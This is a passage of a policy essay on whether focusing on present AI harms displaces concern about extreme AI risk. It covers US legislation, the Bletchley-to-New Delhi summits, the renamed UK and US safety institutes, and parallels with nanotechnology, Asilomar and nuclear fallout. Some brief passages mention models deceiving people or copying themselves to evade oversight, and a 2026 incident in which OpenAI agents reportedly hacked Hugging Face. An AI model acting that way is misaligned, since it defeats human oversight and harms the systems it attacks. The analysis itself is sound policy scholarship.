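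Pre-emption can help people who fear extinction if the federal law is stronger than the state laws it replaces. In July Obernolte and Trahan put the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews. It would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for companies that disobeyed, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). SB 53 gives no state official that power. In return, states could not add their own rules on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, though they could still protect minors.

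In November Trahan changed the terms so that the federal law would be a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her new version would also require audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, which is how many people expect superintelligence to arrive. Obernolte has not signed on, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without him.

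She can consider that because Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. If that is right, anger about power bills may have helped elect a Congress more willing to regulate superintelligence, even though few of those voters had superintelligence in mind. But the pollsters mentioned AI before asking whether it mattered, and the party had plenty of other issues to run on.

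The new majority could still separate the two causes by passing a children's bill first and leaving the FRONTIER Act for later. Fiefia, who plans to bring back his Utah bill, suggested a different split at a debate in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he would let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks. That might suit both groups once Congress has passed a law on catastrophic risks, but until then a state that gave up its own law would have no federal law to replace it.

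## What happened at the AI summits and government safety institutes

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on AI. British officials planned the first around extreme risk, but later hosts widened the agenda until that subject had almost disappeared. The summits are therefore a good test of whether attention to present harms pushes existential risk out of official business, since any such effect should appear in what governments discussed and signed.

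### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British organisers concentrated on the dangers that people would misuse the most advanced models, for example in biological attacks, and that developers would lose control of them. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, explains this choice. The organisers didn't want to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought these problems were best dealt with through existing international processes and national policies. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people.

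Critics objected to the AI Safety Summit weeks before it began. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to look beyond the most advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the ethics of AI, thought a global "AI safety" regime could reasonably cover poor labour practices, environmental damage and the power of large companies.

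Present harms got some time at Bletchley. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had four discussions of risk on the first day, one of which covered elections, bias, crime and inequality.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the chairs' summaries of the group discussions. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule out such a risk from future models. It suggested that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development. The group on society also used the word "existential", describing AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

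Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but didn't mention extinction. They also called bias, privacy and fairness critically important, and welcomed other forums' work on them. The summit put catastrophic risk on the agenda but treated existential risk only as an open question for one of the discussion groups.

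### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit gave more attention to present harms. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one ministerial session on safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. Leaders also made innovation and inclusivity official goals alongside safety.

At Seoul, governments agreed on more about loss of control than they had at Bletchley, the opposite of what we would expect if present harms had displaced extreme risk. In a statement reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers recognised severe risks from models that could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Before the next summit in France, they also planned to propose thresholds at which a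 model's risks would count as severe.

The Seoul summit shows that governments can link present harms and extreme risks without saying less about the extreme risks. However, Seoul's more detailed language had less international support than Bletchley's, because China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Only ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the European Union supported the ministers' statement.

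Ministers in Seoul also discussed the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 scientists led by Yoshua Bengio wrote after the Bletchley summit. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part. The full report of January 2025 covers both kinds of risk. It groups bias and loss of control together as malfunctions, and has sections on job losses, privacy and the environment. The scientists could assess the evidence for each risk without agreeing on which mattered most.

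### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the president of the European Commission then announced a €200 billion fund.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who with Cave had called in 2019 for bridging the two kinds of concern, was in Paris for the summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, he says that discussions of risk were "excised". Participants hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats in hotels around the city, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report was held in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

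The organisers also dropped the work that governments and companies had begun in Seoul. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says the programme left out companies' reports on the safety plans they had promised there. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the summit also ignored the commitments to set risk thresholds.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris summit's final statement. It promised "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI but contained no substantial commitments on safety, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the AI ethics and law scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, inclusion and the future of work. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk, condemned the shift in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris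 AI Anti-Safety Summit*, complaining that the text reportedly avoided loss of control to focus on "DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms at the summit was "notably muted" too, although the statement looked like derailment because both sides thought it had replaced extreme risk with present harms. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that the organisers had meant to tackle dangers such as job losses and climate damage, but the event largely celebrated AI's benefits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the audience that the biggest risk might be missing out.

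The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Britain wanted more on national security and more practical detail about global governance. In *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, the American vice-president said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Many people suspected that his government also disliked the language on diversity. The previous administration had accepted similar language in Seoul, where leaders promised to promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". The change of president therefore mattered more than the language itself, but linking AI safety to diversity could now lead the United States to reject a declaration.

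### New Delhi, February 2026

After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against covering extreme risk, economic growth and social harms together at the next summit. He expected a mixed agenda to worsen tensions between the communities and produce weak results for all of them. He wanted a separate process for security risks, partly because Washington would be more likely to accept a narrower focus. This is consistent with his earlier call to bridge the communities, since researchers can learn from each other's work without negotiating a joint text.

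India's AI Impact Summit left most risks out rather than mixing them. Earlier summits had placed significant emphasis on risks from advanced AI and on safeguards, while India "widened the lens" to economic growth and development, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The summit closed with what *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) called a $200 billion boost.

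The New Delhi declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and growth. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, nor does it mention bias or privacy. The passages closest to these topics concern "secure and trusted AI", retraining workers and saving energy. Nearly all of its initiatives are voluntary. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations as supporters, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States, Britain and China all signed.

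### What displaced extreme risk?

| Summit | Catastrophe or loss of control in the agreed texts | Present harms in the agreed texts | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Bias, privacy and fairness, mainly for other forums | Both signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Models that evade human oversight; plans for risk thresholds | Privacy, workers, diversity and energy use | Only the US signed |
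| Paris, 2025 | No substantial commitments | Human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work | Only China signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Retraining and energy use | Both signed |

Attention to present harms is a poor explanation for why extreme risk faded across the summits. In Seoul, present harms got more space, but the language on loss of control also became more specific. Present harms seem to have replaced extreme risk only in the Paris statement, and they got little attention at the event itself. A year later, bias and privacy had also disappeared from the summit statement, which would be unlikely if campaigners on present harms had taken over the summits.

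Economic growth fits what happened at the summits much better. Governments opened their Bletchley declaration with AI's opportunities, made innovation a goal in Seoul and the main theme in Paris, and wrote about little else by New Delhi. The hosts had an obvious motive to emphasize growth, because a summit that draws heads of state and technology executives is a good place to announce investments. Transformer describes Paris as a showcase for French companies such as Mistral.

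Rivalry between states probably strengthened the motive of economic growth. The European Policy Centre blames the race between the United States and China for the shift away from safety. Europe, long the leading maker of AI rules, also worried about falling behind. Its leaders made clear in Paris that they now cared mainly about competition, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Rivalry and growth are hard to separate as motives, because a government that fears losing a race has more reason to court investors.

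There is also evidence of direct American pressure. The Times reported during the Paris summit that the United States wanted the statement to omit existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. So the American government objected to mentioning both existential risk and a present harm. But this pressure can't fully explain why the statement left out extreme risk. The organisers kept the environment in the statement, and according to Transformer, the final text was identical to a draft it had leaked the week before. The organisers probably had their own reasons, unless the Americans had objected before they wrote the draft.

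Present harms may still have made the French decision easier to defend. A host who drops extinction risk in favour of human rights and sustainable AI can expect some approval from AI ethicists, as Tasioulas and colleagues showed. That would be a weak form of derailment, because the focus on economic growth had already displaced extinction risk and present harms only provided a more respectable justification.

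Existential risk may also never have had much support to lose. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argues that the warnings of 2023 left policymakers embarrassed to endorse fears that sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety" to avoid choosing. The writer is a critic of talk about extinction, but the Bletchley declaration fits the argument, since governments could sign it without accepting that AI might kill everyone.

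### Britain's institute drops bias

The safety institutes better show what governments are willing to fund. After the Bletchley summit, the British government told Parliament that its new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that its work wouldn't change. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had (Kyle, 2025). His claim is hard to reconcile with the original promise to study bias, though the institute may never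 have done much work on it.

The announcement mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse but not loss of control, though the government had not dropped that concern. The same day, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He added that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it at all costs. The institute's first grant scheme under its new name also paid for research on keeping control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

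The institute kept its work on loss of control after giving up bias, as people who favour separation might have hoped. But it didn't give up all work on present harms, since its new criminal misuse team would study how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government dropped the subjects that caused political arguments and kept those it could describe as crime or national security.

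### America's institute loses "safety"

The American safety institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss many of the institute's staff in a wider purge of recently hired federal employees. The staff had also not been invited to the Paris summit, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), which described innovation, national security and competition as the main forces behind the White House's AI policy.

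The institute survived, perhaps because it had some support inside the government. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025). In June he turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and told CAISI to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

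Lutnick did not mention loss of control in his statement, but he directed CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Methods for finding a foreign government's hidden instructions might also help find a model's hidden goals. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support.

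People who work on present harms had less reason to be pleased. NIST ran a consortium of outside organisations to support the institute, and one member recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that she asked every working group to consider bias and discrimination. Instead, the group on society and technology became one on safety and security. This is evidence of the reverse effect, that a focus on security pushed present harms aside.

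Around the end of May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name. It said the group would focus on innovation and AI adoption, with six teams working on how to measure and evaluate AI, according to The National (2026).

### The campaign against "woke AI"

At the same time, the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", meaning models it thought favoured left-wing views on race and gender. Vance promised in his Paris speech to keep AI "free from ideological bias", according to Deseret News (2025). On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He told the audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", Axios (2025) reported.

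President Trump's order on "woke AI" tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order applies to government purchases, and its text in the Federal Register (2025) says the government should hesitate to regulate models that companies sell privately. It cites one model's answer that people should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI", according to Fetaverse's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

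The order is about what chatbots say, and it doesn't dispute the idea that advanced AI could escape human control. In an AI action plan published the same day, the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also proposed a research programme, with CAISI's help, on how to understand and control AI systems. At least on paper, the administration could reject work on bias without rejecting work on control.

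Other officials were less careful about the distinction. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using Democratic states such as California to sneak in "woke AI" and other regulation. Anthropic had just supported SB 53, and Sacks used the label even though that bill left out diversity. This is the clearest case of a senior official using the label against advocates of AI safety, and it supports Krueger's claim that the association gave opponents a weapon. It doesn't show that the label changed any decision, because Sacks also objected to state regulation in general.

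### Did dropping present harms protect the institutes?

Both institutes kept some work on dangerous AI after their governments turned against work on bias, so dropping that work on bias may have helped them. The evidence would be stronger if either government had kept bias in its institute's remit and then closed the institute, but neither did. The American staff cuts are poor evidence because they also affected agencies with no connection to AI.

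National security concerns explain more about which work survived. Both governments protected work on weapons and cyberattacks, dangers that officials already know how to think about. Loss of control fared less well, although Kyle, unlike Lutnick, named it openly. A campaigner who stopped raising present harms would still have had to persuade Lutnick that loss of control was "demonstrable".

In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack was both a cybersecurity incident and a loss of control, so CAISI could study it under its existing instructions.

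## Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA: what became of the larger fears

Nanotechnology and genetic engineering both came to officials' attention along with warnings of a possible catastrophe. Some people feared that tiny machines might copy themselves until they had consumed the living world, and others that bacteria with new genes might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. Officials also had other dangers to consider, and enough time has passed to see which dangers they acted on and what became of the rest.

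Stix and Maas want the two AI communities to work together on policy without settling their differences, and they cite the history of both technologies in support. They think that nanotechnology researchers missed an opportunity by quarrelling in public, and that genetic engineers gained influence by agreeing on shared standards.

### Drexler's assemblers and "grey goo"

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" to a wide audience in his book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely, a process now called molecular manufacturing. Drexler thought it could produce almost anything cheaply, repair human cells and help people settle in space.

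An assembler could also build another assembler. If every assembler copied itself once per round, one assembler would become more than a billion after 30 rounds. Drexler warned that assemblers that escaped control could use up everything on Earth and leave a dead planet covered in "grey goo". He thought the technology was inevitable, so he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for it.

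Most scientists who heard about this considered it science fiction, according to *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a history based on interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and press reports. But they liked the word "nanotechnology", and by the late 1980s research bodies were applying it to any work at a scale of up to about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which includes a good deal of ordinary physics and chemistry.

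The prospect of funding made the word "nanotechnology" more attractive. In the 1990s American funding for medical research was growing fast while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a national nanotechnology programme was one way to get Congress excited about those fields. Scientists used Drexler's grand promises to promote the programme, and a physicist recalled that some of them had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that would cost billions of dollars.

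After that, the dangers Drexler had described became a liability for nanotechnology researchers. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of 1.58 million copies. Prince Charles also expressed concern. Scientists had recently watched public opposition block genetically modified food in Europe and feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. The biophysicist Steven Block said that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

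Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes how speculative claims first gave the field legitimacy, after which people in it drew the term "toward the present" so that the field could start producing results. Seth Baum, who sees a parallel with AI, summarises Selin's account as one in which a mainstream majority sought attention and funding for existing and near-term nanotechnology at the expense of its long-term potential. Selin's earlier *Time Matters* (2006), based on 17 interviews, attributed some of the confusion over what counted as nanotechnology to people's different time horizons. People used the same word for better drug delivery in a few years and for machines that eat cancer cells.

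### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and lobbied for the national programme. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. Ten years later he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To place one atom, he argued, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would be made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

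The two men argued about this in four letters, which the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News published on 1 December 2003 with an introduction by its editor (Rudy Baum, 2003, *Nanotechnology*). Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers and would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so machines like them could never make steel or a silicon crystal.

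Drexler then explained that he had in mind a miniature factory with computers and conveyors, and no water or enzymes. It would control where molecules went, keeping apart those that might react in unwanted ways. This did not persuade Smalley, who replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that guiding the reaction properly takes something very like an enzyme, but he did not persuade Drexler either.

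They also disagreed about the effect of warnings. Drexler accused Smalley of denying long-term dangers out of fear for research funding. Drexler thought the dangers were a reason for America and its allies to do more research, and that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash. Smalley replied that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children." He described reading the 30 best essays that students in one school district had written before he came to speak. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

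Smalley acknowledged "real risks" but didn't name any. He rejected the larger fear because he thought it rested on bad chemistry and was bad for children, and he didn't ask anyone to worry about a nearer hazard instead.

### What Congress did about self-replicating machines

Nanotechnology already posed a more immediate hazard. Particles a few nanometres across may be toxic even when larger pieces of the same material are harmless, partly because they have so much surface area for their mass. A gram of particles 10 nanometres wide has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of particles 10 micrometres wide.

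Both dangers came up in April 2003 at a congressional hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified about the long term, and the chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. Granqvist and Laurila conclude from the transcript that the long-term risks dominated and drew attention away from the short-term ones. If they are right, this was the kind of displacement that AI ethics researchers complain about.

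The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December, two days after the letters appeared, and put the larger fear on the policy agenda. U.S. Congress (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and required officials to consider ethical and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a one-time study of whether responsible development required new standards or strategies, covering self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

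Drexler's supporters had wanted more. An earlier version of the bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as when water freezes into ice crystals. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, pointed out that scientists had already achieved self-assembly, so the new study would be useless for judging his ideas. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed.

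The expert committee looked at the broader question anyway. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), it readily agreed that self-assembly was feasible, then considered systems that could build complex objects with molecular precision. It saw no fundamental physical barrier to carving patterns at the scale of single atoms. But it described a wide gap between laboratory results and the popular idea of cheaply building computers or houses from molecules, which would require very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect efficiency. Drexler's side had offered technical arguments that machines could achieve all this, and the committee reported them without treating them as a demonstration.

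By then officials were mostly concerned with particles. Futurists were absent from a major government workshop on nanotechnology and society in December 2003, and its report concentrated on nanomaterials, social inequality and education. In Britain, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and for rules to control exposure. It found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. American officials came to take a similar view, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*, a guide for legislators, discusses the need for more information on environmental, health and safety effects.

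### Did toxicity push out grey goo?

According to Granqvist and Laurila, scientists responded to the publicity around *Prey* and Joy's article by trying to redirect attention to risks they considered more plausible, such as the toxicity of nanomaterials. This fits the definition of derailment, although the scientists may well have been right about which risks were plausible.

But Smalley was already dismissing Drexler's vision in testimony to Congress in 1999, four years earlier. Researchers wanted to protect their funding and companies wanted to protect their reputations, so both had reason to reject grey goo even if every nanoparticle had been harmless. Drexler (2004) accused a "funding coalition" of shutting out his ideas for fear that public concern would interfere with research money. He was not neutral, but the interviews with scientists and lobbyists support much of what he said about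 money. Concern about toxicity mainly let researchers dismiss the larger fear without claiming that their field was safe.

Even Drexler, who had made grey goo famous, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* in June 2004. He still thought that no physical law ruled out runaway replication, but he now believed that a desktop factory that could not replicate would be simpler and more efficient. Nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway machine. He regretted choosing such a catchy name.

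Drexler still worried about molecular manufacturing. He thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with it, including making powerful weapons, and complained that fears of grey goo had diverted attention from this. The distraction he described came from another speculative danger rather than from present harms.

The grey goo scenario therefore seems to have been rejected mostly on its merits. We can be less confident that this is true of molecular manufacturing as a whole, because industry lobbied against the study that would have examined it directly. When officials stopped discussing self-replicating machines, they also had less reason to discuss the weapons Drexler had warned about, although his retreat on grey goo had not made those weapons any less likely.

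### Did the quarrel cost the field its influence?

Stix and Maas say that the Drexler–Smalley debate cemented a caricature of nanotechnology, and that a fragmented community missed a chance to promote responsible development together. They rely on Kaplan and Radin's study of the debate, *Bounding an emerging technology*, which gives the press much of the responsibility. It concludes that people at publications such as Chemical & Engineering News recruited Drexler and Smalley as part of an effort to reduce a complex set of uncertainties to two polarised views.

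The quarrel did little damage to nanotechnology's standing with Congress, which authorised billions of dollars for the field in the same week. Twenty years later, PCAST (2023), the president's council of science advisers, recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 act because nanotechnology had become so well established. Drexler's supporters, however, lost influence. The Foresight Institute received no government funding, and by 2005 it was playing down self-replication and adding short-term applications to its programme.

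The two sides could have united only if one gave up its main claim or if they found something to request together without agreeing on the science. The original feasibility study was a good candidate. Drexler repeatedly asked for an independent review, and The New Atlantis argued that Smalley should have welcomed the chance to prove Drexler wrong. Stix and Maas are therefore right that there was an opportunity, but mainstream researchers, the stronger party, had little to gain from taking it. They already had their funding, and an official study of assemblers might have brought more publicity for grey goo.

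The 2003 act is a mixed precedent for linking existential risk to present harms. It addressed self-replicating machines alongside ordinary environmental concerns, which might not have happened in a separate bill. But it provided only for a one-time study of them, and left the continuing programme to agencies whose researchers mostly thought Drexler's machines were fantasy. Including a danger in a linked law achieves much less if the people who carry out the law don't believe in it.

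The comparison with AI is limited because progress in today's AI has made the larger fear easier to believe. Seth Baum noted in 2018 that advances in deep learning had raised interest in near-term AI and made dramatic predictions about future AI seem more plausible. Nanotechnology's early products, such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, gave no reason to expect an assembler. AI researchers would therefore find it harder to keep the useful part of their field while dismissing the frightening part as fiction.

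### Recombinant DNA: from a moratorium to federal rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus causes tumours in rodents, other scientists worried that an escaped strain might spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

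In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone the experiments that worried them most. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists generally respected it.

About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments would need little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They thought some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

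In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines. Laboratories it funded had to follow them or risk losing their funding. The guidelines came 23 months after scientists' public warning, which is very fast by the standards of the AI laws and summits.

Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, however. The hazard the scientists chose to regulate was more immediate than the others, because researchers could already do the experiments, but it was still speculative, and the scientists feared it could be catastrophic. Asilomar therefore does not show a documented harm taking precedence over an imagined disaster. In that respect it resembles a meeting about AI escaping human control more than one about biased hiring software.

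### What Asilomar left off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Both raised political and moral questions that biologists were unlikely to settle in a few days, and the organisers wanted agreement on laboratory safety.

An international convention banning biological weapons had been signed in 1972 and took effect a month after the conference. But it included no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly building a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Laboratory guidelines would not have stopped that programme, but they might have made American officials think earlier about civilian research that others could misuse. The United States set up a standing advisory board on that problem only in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

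Altering human genes had a different history. In the 1980s the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research began to consider proposals to treat patients by changing their genes, and it helped clear the way for the first approved American trial in 1990. Whether to make changes that children would inherit remained a largely open question. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in urging researchers not to attempt such changes, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

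This suggests that an institution built for one danger can take on another if it already has power over the people involved. Gene therapy researchers needed federal money and worked in hospitals and universities that already answered to the NIH, so the committee could extend its reviews to them. It had no such power over Soviet weapons scientists, who needed nothing from it. An AI regulator that inspects companies' products could start to test them for loss of control, but it would have no power over a laboratory that never submits its models.

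### Two readings of Asilomar

On a favourable reading, the organisers succeeded because they kept to one question. If they had tried to settle the ethics of redesigning people, they might not have agreed on any safety rules. Stix and Maas call the conference a landmark of cooperation and cite the view that its open discussion stimulated public interest and gave policymakers a firmer basis for debating the social and environmental issues.

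Critics, including the historian Susan Wright, argue that the organisers turned a question about how society should use genetic engineering into a technical one about containing bacteria, which biologists could answer themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents eventually let them go ahead with some extra precautions, so this dispute was also settled as a matter of laboratory safety.

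Narrowing the debate to safety also made the rules easier to loosen. As researchers gained experience and found no sign of the epidemics they had feared, the NIH relaxed its guidelines, starting in the late 1970s. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none of them. This outcome was reasonable if the only question was whether the bacteria were safe, but it left no law specifically addressing the wider questions.

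Both readings fit the facts. The narrow agenda probably both sped up the guidelines and helped biologists keep control of the subject. It is less clear that a wider agenda would have produced anything better, since governments were free to take up weapons and human alteration elsewhere and were mostly slow to do so.

Stix and Maas use Asilomar to argue for cooperation between communities with different concerns, but it is better evidence for separation. The participants belonged mostly to one profession, and they reached agreement by leaving out the subjects that would have divided them. That should encourage campaigners who want a meeting or a law devoted to loss of control, but worry those who expect someone else to set the agenda, because the organisers could leave out AI's existential risk, as happened in Paris and New Delhi.

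Berg identified a condition for Asilomar's success that AI does not meet. In Nature in 2008, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. In 1975 most genetic engineers depended on public grants, which gave the NIH a simple way to make them comply. Companies now build the most advanced AI with investors' money, so a government that wanted similar rules would have to pass a law.

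## Nuclear fallout and climate change: what followed when a nearer harm was stressed

Most people find nuclear war and climate change hard to picture, but the sources of both dangers also cause nearer harms. Nuclear tests put radioactive material into children's milk, and coal-fired power stations emit particles that damage people's lungs. Many campaigners stressed these harms, hoping to win action on the larger danger, much as some people now recommend for AI.

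### Bravo, strontium-90 and baby teeth

In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, reached a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill and one of them died.

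Americans soon found fallout closer to home. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) mentions radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. Strontium-90 resembles calcium chemically, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. In December 1958, scientists and residents in St Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to measure it. The physician Louise Reiss, who led the survey, published the first results in 1961. Levels had risen among children born in the early 1950s, and later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The survey measured exposure, not illness, but it gave parents evidence from their own children's bodies.

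The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which peace activists founded in 1957, used parents' alarm. One of its advertisements, captioned "Dr. Spock Is Worried," showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known pediatrician, frowning at a little girl.

Concern about fallout did not crowd out fear of nuclear war. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, a far larger share than has ever named AI. But Americans had other reasons to fear war, including new Soviet missiles and air-raid drills in schools, so the poll can't show that concern about fallout increased that fear.

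### A ban that left out underground tests

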